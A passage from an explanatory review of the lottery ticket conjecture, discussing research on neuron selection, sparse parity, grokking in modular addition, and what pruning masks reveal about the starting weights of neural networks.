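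A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Edge-popup searches for weights that work without training, while iterative pruning searches for weights that train well, so the two could favour different subnetworks even if gradient descent does select one present at the start. And in the networks Grosse and Backes tested, iterative pruning did not find the same mask twice from one starting point, so it would be unlikely to match a mask found by another method.

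### A race between neurons

Selection among whole neurons is easier to study, because the equations for a small network can be used to work out which neurons grow. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, analysed two-class classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, assuming small starting weights and a low learning rate.

A hidden neuron's incoming weights form a vector. The vector's direction determines which inputs the neuron responds to, and its length determines how strongly. The neuron's outgoing weights form another vector, with one weight for each class's output. Because activations are cut off at zero, a neuron learns only from the examples that activate it.

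Training first turns the neurons, a process called alignment. The outgoing weights settle into one of two directions: they raise the score of class 1 and lower that of class 2, or the reverse. The incoming weights turn towards a target direction. At the start the network gives both classes a probability of about one half, so every example has the same size of error, and the target for a neuron that supports class 1 is simply

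(sum of the class 1 examples that activate it) − (sum of the class 2 examples that activate it)

Neurons that start in similar directions respond to similar examples, so they have similar targets and form a group.

Earlier work had treated alignment as complete before the neurons began to grow. Pinson found that the two overlap. A neuron nearly at right angles to its target turns quickly and hardly grows, while one close to its target is already growing. This is the stage Pinson calls unlocking. Let δ be the angle between a neuron's incoming weights and its target, and let a be the length of its incoming vector times the length of its outgoing vector. While the error is still large,

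da/dt = c · cos(δ) · a

where c is the same for all neurons in a group. If δ changes slowly, a grows exponentially at the rate c · cos(δ), so even a small difference in angle gets larger and larger. For two neurons that start at the same size, with angles of 10° and 40°, the rates are 0.98c and 0.77c. By the time c · t reaches 10, the better-aligned neuron has grown by a factor of about 19,000 and the other by about 2,100. A modest difference in angle has become a ninefold difference in size.

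In the third stage, racing, the largest neurons begin to solve the task, which reduces the error. Since c depends on the error, it falls for the whole group, and the slower neurons stop growing while they are still small. Pruning can then remove them with little loss in performance. More complex data have more target directions, so the same number of neurons splits into more groups with fewer neurons in each, and pruning can remove less of the trained network.

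This gives the second and third premises of the conjecture a specific mechanism. The gradient favours neurons that start closer to their target, and training amplifies their advantage.

Pinson tested the account on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels each, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 hidden neurons. With 200 training images and very small starting weights, a neuron's angle at initialization largely predicted its eventual size. By step 500, shortly before the loss dropped, the angle was a better predictor, and the neurons' sizes followed the predicted exponential curve. After training, merging neurons that pointed in almost the same direction reduced their number from 250 to 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

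The pattern was weaker under more usual conditions. With starting weights of a conventional size, the early plateau in the loss disappeared, the exponential growth was less distinct, and merging neurons harmed the network. With 2,000 training images, the differences between winners and losers shrank further. Early angles still predicted final size in both cases. Pinson shows these relationships as scatter plots without giving a correlation, so it is hard to say how well the starting angle predicts final size.

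The account itself implies that a perfect forecast from the starting angles is impossible:

- As neurons turn in the first steps, different examples activate them, which moves their targets.
- Groups run at different speeds. In an artificial dataset with four clusters of points at different distances from the origin, the loss fell in four separate drops. Pruning after the first drop could have removed neurons that the later ones needed.
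- Once the loss has fallen, the targets can move again, because they then depend on finer properties of the data than the average of each class. A neuron that began badly placed may find itself close to a new target.

Pinson suggests that the race also explains why the signs of a ticket's starting weights matter more than their sizes. A short calculation supports this. If a vector's entries come from a bell curve, and all are set to the same size but keep their signs, the new vector is at an angle of about 37° to the original (a cosine of 0.80). Fresh random weights would on average be at a right angle to the original. Keeping the signs therefore preserves most of a neuron's direction, and so most of any advantage it had in the race.

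Pinson's results are harder to reconcile with Grosse and Backes's finding that training noise changes the ticket from one run to the next. Grosse and Backes used masks over single weights in deeper networks, whereas Pinson measured whole neurons in a network with one hidden layer. Starting angles would probably predict winners best in small networks like LeNet, whose outcome is stable from initialization. Pinson also did not rewind the winning neurons and train them alone, so the experiments link starting angle to growth but do not show that the winners would be winning tickets in the original sense.

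The winners' initial advantage can also be small. In 1,024 dimensions, a random vector is almost at a right angle to any fixed direction. The best of 250 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.09 with it, an angle of 85°. This is only a rough guide, because Pinson's targets change with the examples that activate the neuron. But it shows how a neuron could win while still having to turn almost all the way to its target, which the data would determine.

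### Lucky neurons in sparse parity

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied a task in which a neuron's luck is easy to count. A light bulb has n switches, but only k of them affect it, and each of those k turns it on or off whatever the others are doing. The learner sees random settings of all the switches, together with the state of the bulb, and has to work out which k matter. If each switch xᵢ is 1 or −1 and S is the set of switches that matter, the label is

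y = product of xᵢ over all i in S

This is the sparse parity problem. It is hard because knowing only some of the relevant switches doesn't help predict whether the bulb is on. For example, if switches 2, 7 and 11 control the bulb, it is on in half the examples with any given setting of switches 2 and 7, so someone who has found only those two can do no better than guess.

In principle, about k · log n examples contain enough information to identify the switches. Finding them is the difficulty, since with 50 switches of which 5 matter there are 2,118,760 possible sets. Edelman and colleagues adapted a known argument to show what gradient descent has to spend. Take a network with r weights that trains for T steps with gradients accurate to within τ, which takes about 1/τ² examples. If

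rT / (τ²δ) ≤ half the number of possible sets

then for at least one of those sets, training learns nothing about the answer with probability at least 1 − δ. A network can escape this limit by being larger, training longer, seeing more data or being lucky, and it can trade one of these for another.

A wider network, meaning one with more hidden neurons, is more likely to contain a lucky neuron. The theory uses an unusual initialization in which each hidden neuron starts with s incoming weights set to 1 and the rest at or near zero, though training may change all of them. When s is larger than k, a neuron is lucky if its s starting inputs happen to include all k relevant switches. The chance of this is roughly (s/n)ᵏ, where n is the total number of switches. For a lucky neuron, the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant switches. This difference is larger when the neuron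 starts with fewer inputs, so it takes fewer examples to detect.

If only 4 of 100 switches matter and each neuron starts with 20 of them as inputs, about one neuron in 600 will have all 4. Such a neuron needs roughly 5³ = 125 times fewer examples than one that starts with all 100. A narrow network will probably have no such neurons, but a network with several thousand neurons will have a few. Gradient descent trains all the neurons at once, so a wide network searches many sets of inputs in parallel. Edelman and colleagues proved that, for suitable settings, the whole network then learns the task.

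They also trained about 200,000 networks, with 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and with less data, and extra width never reduced the success rate by more than the margin of error. The proofs depend on the special initialization, but networks with ordinary dense starting weights showed a similar pattern.

A smaller experiment tested the lucky neurons directly. The team trained 100 hidden neurons on a task with 50 switches, of which 5 mattered, starting each neuron with two non-zero incoming weights. After training, they kept the 5 neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their initial weights, and trained them alone several times, each with the examples in a different random order. The small network's error started high and then fell quickly. Most networks of the same size with new random weights did not learn this way.

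This experiment comes closer to testing the conjecture than the usual ticket experiment. Training the whole network singled out five neurons, and those five had unusually good starting weights, even when the examples came in a new order. The result gives some support to the second, third and fourth premises, though it comes from one small network on an artificial task. Edelman and colleagues also found that wider networks with sparse starting weights often did better on 16 ordinary tabular datasets, such as credit records. They take this as a sign that the same search happens there, but width can help for other reasons, and they did not trace individual neurons in those networks.

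### How much of a circuit luck can supply

In the same parity task, the chance that a neuron starts with only relevant inputs falls quickly as its number of inputs grows. With 50 switches of which 5 matter, about one in 122 neurons that start with two inputs has two relevant ones. A network of 100 such neurons has a 56% chance of containing at least one, and a network of 1,000 almost certainly has several. But only one in 2,118,760 neurons that start with five inputs has all the right ones, so a network would need about two million neurons to be likely to contain the finished selection at initialization. Edelman and colleagues believe that gradient descent could pick out the right neurons in such a network, but they leave the proof to future work.

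In these small networks, gradient descent therefore selects among neurons that differ in how well they are placed at the start. Training did not find a finished circuit in either case, since the five rewound parity neurons performed poorly until they were trained, and Pinson's winning neurons had to turn towards directions that came from the data.

Both studies used networks with a single hidden layer, so neither included a circuit like the two attention heads, where a part in one layer is useless until a part in another layer exists. In Nanda's random-token task, training built such a circuit even though neither part was useful on its own. This result does not show whether the heads in the circuit started with better weights than the other heads.

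## Modular addition, where both processes can be measured

Searching for the precursor of an induction head among random weights is difficult because nobody knows what it would look like. Modular addition avoids this problem because the weights of a small network that has learned the task follow a simple formula, so researchers can measure how closely the starting weights already matched it.

### Adding on a clock

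Addition modulo 23 works like addition on a clock with 23 hours, numbered 0 to 22. Adding 12 hours to 15 gives 27, which this clock shows as 4, so 15 + 12 = 4 modulo 23. Researchers use a prime such as 23 because it simplifies the mathematics. There are 23 × 23 = 529 possible pairs of numbers. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 follows 4.

Trained networks solve the task with waves. Take a frequency k and let ω = 2πk/p, where p is the number of hours on the clock. If each number a sits at the angle ωa on a circle, then adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. The network can score every possible answer c with

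cos(ω(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Separate waves for a and b are enough to build this score, because cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 1 and p = 23, an answer that is off by one scores 0.963, while the right answer scores 1. At other frequencies, different wrong answers score high, so adding several waves widens the gap between the right answer and the rest. Summed over all 11 distinct frequencies (numbers 12 to 22 repeat the first 11), the right answer scores 11 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

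### Progress before the jump in test accuracy

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call it grokking when a network generalizes long after memorizing its training data.

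The finished network used five of the 56 available frequencies. In 433 of its 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Deleting any of the five from the network's output raised the loss sharply, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

This gave Nanda and colleagues two ways to measure progress. The restricted loss is computed with only the five key frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as those frequencies become sufficient to solve the task. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed. Memorized answers do not depend on any small set of frequencies, so the excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorization and rises once it relies on the five frequencies.

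| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit developed for 8,000 epochs while the test loss hardly changed, because the memorized solution was still affecting the outputs. The circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes what the network memorized. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, and with enough training data they generalized without a delay.

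Both measures can be computed only after training, because they use the five frequencies found in the finished network. They show when those frequencies became useful but not why the network ended up with those five out of 56.

### Every frequency in every neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer in the starting weights. Their network adds modulo 23 and has one layer of 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron has 23 incoming weights, one for each number, and 23 outgoing weights, one for each possible result. In the main experiments the network trained on all 529 pairs, so there were no unseen pairs and no grokking.

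Any list of 23 numbers can be written as a constant plus 11 waves, one for each frequency. Every frequency is therefore present in every neuron at the start, but this would be true even of a network that could not learn to add. Neurons differ in the strength of each wave. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, then on average each frequency accounts for one eleventh (about 9%) of the variation in a neuron's weights, and the strongest accounts for about 27%.

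After training, a single frequency accounts for almost all of it. For a neuron with frequency ω, the weights are close to

incoming weight for number j: α · cos(ωj + φ)

outgoing weight for answer j: β · cos(ωj + ψ)

Here α and β are the magnitudes of the two waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, which set where the waves peak. Neurons end up with different frequencies, and the 512 neurons together cover all 11.

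The two phases also have to match. Suppose, to simplify, that the neuron squares its input instead of cutting it off at zero. When the inputs are x and y, its activity then contains a wave in x + y with phase 2φ, because squaring doubles the phase. Multiplying by the outgoing weights gives a term proportional to

cos(ω(x + y − j) + 2φ − ψ)

which peaks at the right answer only if ψ = 2φ. The difference D = 2φ − ψ is the neuron's phase misalignment. At 0° the neuron supports the right answer, and at 180° it counts against it. In a random network D can be anything. In the trained network it was close to zero throughout.

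Each neuron also adds unwanted terms to the scores. These depend on φ, so they cancel when the neurons at each frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues call this majority voting, and they proved that it leaves two false peaks in the score, each half as high as the main one. For 15 + 12, the main peak is at 4 and the false peaks are at 7 and 1, which are 15 and 12 doubled on the 23-hour clock. The network still answers correctly because the main peak is higher, and its confidence increases as the weights grow.

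### How a small lead becomes a large one

While the weights are small, the waves in a neuron hardly affect one another, and each follows its own equations:

dα/dt = 2pαβ · cos D

dβ/dt = pα² · cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) · sin D

The main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the appendix has the plus sign, which follows from the equations for the two phases. A wave grows when its misalignment is below 90°, and it grows faster the larger it already is. Its misalignment shrinks at the same time, which speeds up the growth further.

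When a wave is aligned and α and β are in their natural ratio, α = √2 · β, the equations reduce in suitable units to

db/dt = b², with the solution b(t) = b₀ / (1 − b₀t)

The first two of the four waves in the table follow this simplified law. The last two start out of alignment, so describing them also requires the equation for D.

| Starting size | Starting misalignment | Size at time 4 | Size at time 8 |
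|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0° | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | 0° | 0.23 | 3.00 |
| 0.12 | 60° | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.12 | 90° | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The size ratio between the two aligned waves grows from 1.2 to 6. Under exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed at 1.2. (In Pinson's race between neurons, the leaders pulled away because their growth rates differed.) A misalignment of 60° removes most of the larger wave's advantage, and a misalignment of 90° leaves it slightly smaller than the wave that started smaller. The outcome therefore depends on both size and alignment. Under this law, the second wave would become infinite shortly after time 8, so the law can only describe the early period, before the network's predictions begin to change and slow the growth.

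He et al. describe the frequencies as competing, and call each one's starting magnitudes and misalignment its lottery ticket. In these equations, however, no frequency slows another down; the slower ones just fall too far behind to matter.

### What is proved and what is observed

The proofs assume that the network trains on every pair, that its starting weights are very small and that its neurons square their inputs (the quadratic activation). He and colleagues proved that, under those conditions, a neuron that starts with a single frequency keeps it through early training while its phases move into alignment. They also proved that if a neuron starts with all the frequencies at equal magnitude, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate with high probability. With 11 random angles between 0° and 180°, the smallest averages 15°, so under these conditions the dominant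 frequency is typically nearly aligned before training begins.

The paper's introduction describes the proof as covering the frequency with the largest magnitude and the smallest misalignment, but the theorem about competing frequencies assumes equal magnitudes. The evidence that a larger starting magnitude helps therefore comes from the equations and from simulations, which also used quadratic neurons. In those simulations, waves that started larger and better aligned were larger after 10,000 steps.

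The proofs are strongest for quadratic neurons, but the main network used ReLU neurons, which worked better in practice. One reason to expect the theory to carry over is that replacing ReLU with squaring *after* training left accuracy at 100%. Replacing it with x or x³, which lack the symmetrical part that ReLU and squaring share, reduced accuracy to about 4%, which is chance. ReLU neurons that began with one frequency mostly kept it, with small amounts leaking into its multiples. Training with quadratic neurons from the start was often unstable because the few neurons with the best starting phases grew so fast that they dominated the output.

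### Grokking in the same network

To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained on three quarters of the pairs and added strong weight decay. They divide what followed into three stages:

1. During memorization, which lasted about 2,200 steps, the network fitted all the training pairs. The frequencies in each neuron were already growing at different rates, but the incomplete data left a lot of noise around the leading one.
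2. Until about step 10,000, the loss continued to enlarge the leading frequency while weight decay removed the others. The test loss fell sharply.
3. After that, the training loss was so small that weight decay did nearly all the work. The weights shrank, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

Test accuracy had already reached about 70% by the end of the first stage, but only because the network got a test pair such as 12 + 15 right if it had trained on 15 + 12. It failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order, so it had not really generalized. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) reports a similar plateau for modular addition but not for modular division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer.

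The network also memorized some pairs before others. By step 1,000 it had learned the pairs that appeared in the training data both ways round, but its accuracy on those that appeared only one way round had dropped to zero. It learned these later.

The stages do not exactly match those of Nanda and colleagues. In the transformer, the total size of the weights fell while the circuit formed, but in He and colleagues' network it was still rising when the test loss began to drop. The networks, the amount of training data and the strength of weight decay all differed, so either pattern could be specific to its setting. In both networks, however, the waves began to develop before the network could correctly add pairs outside its training data, and weight decay removed what interfered with them.

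### Which frequencies survive in the whole network

The network of He and colleagues had 512 neurons, enough for all 11 frequencies, but many networks end up with only a few. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied which frequencies last. The paper's network turns each number into an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values, and two further layers compute the answer from the embeddings. Each frequency corresponds to a circle on which the embeddings can lie. At the start all the circles are faintly present, and after training three to five remain.

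To measure the influence of the starting embedding, the team trained the network 50 times from each of ten starting embeddings, each time with new random weights in the other layers and a new random choice of data. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. The team also changed one frequency's starting strength by hand. That frequency survived almost every time when it started far stronger than the others, and rarely when it started far weaker. Because the experimenters set the strength themselves, this is good evidence that the starting strength causes survival.

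The starting embedding does not fully determine which frequencies survive, though. The strongest frequency did not always survive, and different runs from the same embedding ended with different frequencies. In another test, Ding and colleagues made two frequencies strong and set the rest to almost zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes dropped the other and built up one that had been nearly absent. Starting strong makes a frequency more likely to survive, but it isn't necessary.

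They also tried to predict survival from each frequency's strength and its growth over the first four steps. A simple classifier was right 83.8% of the time, but most frequencies die. One of the team's experiments used 59 numbers, which gives 29 frequencies. If three to five of those survive, always predicting that a frequency will die is right between 83% and 90% of the time. The classifier's accuracy therefore means little unless its data contained similar numbers of frequencies that survived and frequencies that died. The experiment in which the team changed the strengths is more convincing.

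More frequencies survived when the embedding had more dimensions, and fewer survived when weight decay was stronger. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalize. The surviving frequencies also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency's circle from a trained network, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. So no single frequency present at the start of training could have been a working solution by itself.

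### Dense and sparse subnetworks

Merrill and colleagues studied grokking at the level of whole neurons. Their main task was sparse parity, the light-bulb problem from the previous section, which amounts to adding a few hidden inputs modulo 2. Three of the 40 inputs mattered, and the network had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

At each point in training, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until a prediction changed. The number left shows how many neurons the network was relying on. During memorization, it relied on a dense subnetwork of many neurons. When test accuracy jumped, that number fell by orders of magnitude, and after training it was six in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons are enough to give each of the 2³ = 8 settings of the three inputs its own neuron, and the team also found a construction with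 six. They suggest that the networks use something similar, but did not confirm it. A four-neuron solution also exists, but no run reached it.

The neurons in the final subnetwork were about the same size as the others until shortly before the jump. Then they grew quickly, while the neurons that carried the memorized solution shrank. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between two largely separate subnetworks.

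So the eventual winners did not stand out by size at the start or for most of training. They could still have had the kind of head start that Pinson's winners and Edelman and colleagues' lucky neurons had, because a neuron's overall size does not show that kind of advantage. Similarly, the total size of a neuron's weights in the modular-addition network would not show which of its 11 frequencies was strongest.

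### Tickets from the generalizing phase

If a small subnetwork does the generalizing, it might not need to memorize first when trained alone from its starting weights. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested this on addition modulo 67 in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*. They trained a network with 48 hidden neurons until it generalized, removed the weights closest to zero in a single round, and reset the rest to their initial values. When they retrained this subnetwork, which they call a grokked ticket, its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy, nearly eliminating the long delay before generalization. Removing 70% of the weights shortened the delay most, while removing 90% left too little of the network to generalize.

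A grokked ticket has smaller total weights than the full network and fewer of them, and either could explain its speed. Minegishi and colleagues tested both:

- For total size, they kept every weight of the full network but scaled them all down to match the ticket. These networks generalized much later than the ticket.
- For sparsity, they removed the same share of weights before training, either at random or with SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow. None of these networks generalized as well as the full network, let alone the ticket.

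The choice of weights therefore matters. Neither control separates the effect of the mask from the effect of the initial weights. That would require a run with the same mask and new random weights.

Minegishi and colleagues varied when the mask was taken, making one every 2,000 epochs and rewinding to the same starting weights each time. Masks from before epoch 25,000 gave subnetworks that never fully generalized, and each reached the accuracy the full network had when its mask was taken. Only later masks removed the delay. Because the starting weights were the same, the improvement must have come from what the masks had picked up during training. Plots of the weights are consistent with this. The weights of both the grokked ticket and the full network looked random at the start, but the ticket already had clear waves at epoch 2,000, while the full network had them by epoch 30,000.

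A mask can also turn a memorizing network into one that generalizes. Minegishi and colleagues froze the weights of a network that had memorized its training pairs, then used edge-popup to choose which weights to keep. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 100% for ordinary training with weight decay. Choosing a mask while training with weight decay worked fastest early on, reaching 82% by epoch 600, compared with 53% for weight decay alone. The frozen weights were already trained, not random. According to He and colleagues, a network that has memorized its data already contains waves surrounded by noise, so removing the right weights could uncover them.

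### Where this network's structure comes from

In modular addition, patterns that resemble the final structure are easy to find before training. In Ding and colleagues' random embeddings, once each number has at least as many values as there are numbers on the clock, weighted sums of those values can produce any perfect circle exactly. When the team froze such embeddings and trained only the later layers, the test loss was much lower than with shorter embeddings. But as with masks on a large random network, weighted sums of the same values can also produce every other pattern of that length, and the untrained network's accuracy was about chance.

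Training selects among these possibilities, and the starting weights influence which are selected. In He and colleagues' setting, each neuron's starting values determine which frequency it will carry. In Ding and colleagues' setting, the starting values make some frequencies more likely than others, and the other layers and the choice of training data also affect the outcome. This is the process that the lottery ticket conjecture describes, except that training selects waves spread over all of a neuron's weights, so a mask that keeps some weights and removes others could not isolate one.

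We can also measure what training adds. In a typical neuron, training increases one frequency's share of the variation in the weights from perhaps a quarter to nearly all, and reduces the misalignment to about zero. A wave that starts 60° out of alignment with equal magnitudes is 3.5° out by the time its outgoing magnitude has doubled, so most of the turning happens while the wave is still small. The working algorithm exists only once many neurons have done this and their errors cancel.

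The task determines the kind of structure. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so waves suit it, and they appeared in all these addition networks whatever the random seed. The random initialization determines which neuron carries which frequency. It also supplies the spread of phases around the circle that the algorithm needs for its errors to cancel. He and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very many neurons, an even spread at initialization leads to an even spread after alignment. If every neuron began with the same phase, training would still align them all perfectly, but the errors would remain.

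## What a pruning mask reveals about a network

Most networks, unlike those that learn modular addition, have no known formula to look for in their starting weights. The usual evidence about those weights comes from pruning. Researchers apply a mask to the untrained network and find that the remaining subnetwork trains well or looks organised.

However, a magnitude mask comes from trained weights, so applying it to the starting network adds information from the training data, as it did for the grokked tickets. Any organisation in a masked starting network may therefore come from the starting weights, the mask or a combination of the two.

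### What the mask adds to the rewound weights

In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied what a mask from the end of training contributes to a network early in training. They pruned ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, removing about 20% of the remaining weights in each round.

Their answer is geometric. The weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A mask holds some of the weights at zero, which confines training to a slice of that space. In the earlier network with four connections, any weights that add up to 0.70 solve the task. A mask that keeps the first and third connections leaves a plane, and the solutions on it form the line w₁ + w₃ = 0.70. This task is so easy that every mask that keeps at least one connection leaves a solution. In a heavily pruned ResNet, however, a random mask leads to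 a higher error after training, so a mask that avoids this contains useful information.

To find out what that information is, Paul and colleagues compared the trained networks from consecutive rounds of pruning. At higher sparsities, whenever both were as accurate as the whole network, the straight line between them had no error barrier. When the later one failed to match the whole network, a barrier appeared. They concluded that a successful mask defines a slice that passes through the low-error region around the current solution. In early rounds, setting the smallest weights to zero leaves the network inside this region. In later rounds, it pushes the network out, and retraining from the rewound weights brings it back, until eventually retraining fails to do so.

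This worked only when the rewound weights had already had some training. Rewinding to step 2,000 on CIFAR-10 or step 5,000 on ImageNet gave connected solutions that matched the whole network. Rewinding to initialization, or to step 250 on CIFAR-10 or step 1,250 on ImageNet, gave solutions that were not connected and did not match it, so in these ResNets the mask and the random starting weights were not enough on their own. The later steps worked because, after enough early training, two networks as far apart as the rewound networks of consecutive rounds still end up in the same region, even though one has lost another fifth of its weights.

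Paul and colleagues also explained why pruning many weights at once works less well than pruning a few at a time. Removing weights moves the network through weight space, and the flatter the error is around the solution, the further the network can move without harm. Retraining then produces a new set of small weights to remove in the next round. Further training at the final, low learning rate does not produce this new set, and pruning that relies on such training fails. Each round therefore adds the results of another full training run to the mask. On ImageNet, an error barrier separated the solution found in the first successful round from the one found in the last, even though no barrier separated the solutions from consecutive rounds.

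### Local patterns in fully connected networks

A neuron's receptive field is the part of an image that it takes input from. Convolutional networks have local receptive fields by design, because each neuron takes input from only a small patch. A fully connected network has no such restriction, and its design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours. The network would train just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way.

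Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, pruned such a network after training it on ImageNet32, a set of almost 1.3 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The network had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. Each round trained the network for 100,000 steps, removed 30% of the remaining weights, and reset the rest to their values at step 1,000.

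With about 1% of the weights left, a neuron in the first hidden layer kept 31 of its 3,072 inputs on average, but a few kept far more. Removing those few neurons reduced accuracy much faster than removing the others. The inputs they kept lay close together, often in patches or short lines, and the weights on either side of a line tended to have opposite signs. Neurons in trained convolutional networks detect edges with similar patterns. Accuracy rose from under 9% before pruning to over 12%. Guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1%.

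The starting weights can't have supplied the locality in general, because they were independent random draws with no information about which pixels are adjacent. A few neurons might by chance have begun with larger weights in one patch, but only the data could make such patches matter. Thirteen rounds of pruning leave about 1% of the weights and take about a thousand passes through the images, at 78 per round. Only the mask carried over between rounds. The main result also held when Pellegrini and Biroli rewound the weights to initialization, so the 1,000 steps of early training were not responsible.

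The benefit of pruning shrank with fewer training images. With the smallest training sets, pruning gave no benefit, the neurons kept about as many inputs as random pruning would leave, and those inputs were no longer close together.

The other change kept all the images and altered only the labels, grouping the thousand classes into ten larger ones, either by meaning, such as dogs or devices, or by a rule that mixed unrelated classes. The network reached over 36% accuracy on the meaningful groups and at most 13% on the mixed ones, where it mainly memorized. Pruning improved accuracy and uncovered local patterns only for the meaningful groups. The patterns therefore required both photographs and a task on which the network could generalize.

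Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, changed the images instead. Their artificial images had the same average brightness at each pixel and the same correlations between pairs of pixels as ImageNet32, but no other structure. Sharp edges depend on relations among three or more pixels, so the artificial images had none. Ten rounds of pruning on these images gave masks with no visible pattern.

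Redman and colleagues also compared ways of pruning the network trained on real images. With 97.2% of the weights removed, one large cut gave noisier, less local masks than ten small cuts, and random pruning gave no local patterns. If the local patterns had already been as clear in the full trained network, a single cut should have uncovered them too. So repeated pruning and retraining seem to sharpen the structure as well as expose it.

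To study how this happens, they measured kurtosis, which describes how often a quantity is far from its average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A signal that is 0 for 90% of images and equally likely to be 1 or −1 for the rest has a kurtosis of 10. In an untrained network, each neuron adds up many randomly weighted pixels, so its total input roughly follows a bell curve. The kurtosis of these totals rose with almost every round of pruning, and pruning in rounds raised it more than pruning all at once.

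They then calculated how removing each weight would affect kurtosis. Before any pruning, removing weights later pruned in the first two rounds made the totals less like a bell curve on average, while removing weights that survived until the fourth round or later made the totals more like one. Removing weights pruned in the eighth round continued to make the totals more like a bell curve on average until seven rounds were over, when it began to make them less like one.

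So whether a weight is eventually pruned is related to a property that can be measured at the rewinding point, and the weight's sign and size explain little of this relationship. But the result is an average over many weights, and the measurement uses the images as well as the weights. The experiments also don't establish why magnitude pruning, which never calculates kurtosis, removes weights in this order. Redman and colleagues suggest that this pruning method raises kurtosis as much as possible, but testing that would require comparing every possible choice of weights to remove.

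### Boolean networks with readable features

Unlike edge detectors, the features in a task built from simple logic have an exact form to look for among random weights. Suppose an alarm should sound when all four switches in at least one of several groups are on. This rule is a formula in disjunctive normal form, and each group is a clause.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found that small networks trained on such rules encode them in patterns of positive and negative weights. A neuron can detect that switches 3 and 6 are both on by computing max(0, x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is positive only when both inputs are 1. The network repeats this calculation in several neurons, and the set of neurons a feature uses is its code. Each neuron takes part in several codes, so its weights look confusing until someone sorts them by clause. Adler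 and colleagues also found that these patterns emerge gradually from the random starting weights.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, used these patterns to examine winning tickets. Their network first mixes the inputs with a table of weights C₀, then passes them to a hidden layer with weights W₁. Multiplying the tables gives

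C₁ = W₁C₀

which lists how strongly each original input affects each hidden neuron. For one neuron and one clause of four inputs, C₁ contains four numbers. Bebchuk and Shavit call this combination of neuron and clause a site.

In a neuron that raises the output, the useful pattern is four positive numbers, because the neuron can then respond when all four inputs are on. In a neuron that lowers the output, the useful pattern is one positive and three negative numbers, because the neuron can then respond when one input is on without the others, which counts against the clause. A site is an exact code if its numbers have the right signs and are not too close to zero. A near-code has at most one wrong entry, and a precursor is a near-code that later becomes an exact code.

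Near-codes are common by chance. Four random signs can form 16 patterns, 5 of which have at most one negative sign. In the untrained networks, 37% to 39% of sites were near-codes. Having many near-codes at the start therefore means little unless training makes particular use of them.

### Which near-codes become codes

In the main experiment, Bebchuk and Shavit first trained a dense hidden layer of 32 neurons with 16 inputs each, or 512 weights. They then kept half of each neuron's weights, using a score that estimates how important each weight is to the trained network. Most ticket experiments choose weights by magnitude alone. They rewound the surviving weights and trained the ticket. For comparison, they also trained networks with random masks of the same size.

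A dense 16-neuron layer with 256 weights, as many as the ticket, reached an accuracy of 0.707. Spreading 256 weights at random over 32 neurons gave 0.736, so more neurons helped even when the connections were random. The table gives the other accuracies and the share of sites that began as near-codes, averaged over five random seeds and three kinds of mixing table.

| Network | Accuracy | Near-codes among all sites | Among sites that became its own codes | Among sites that became the dense network's codes |
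|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.736 | 37.0% | 54.6% | 45.6% |
| Ticket from initialization | 0.767 | 37.1% | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 0.769 | 39.4% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| Dense network | 0.771 | 38.9% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

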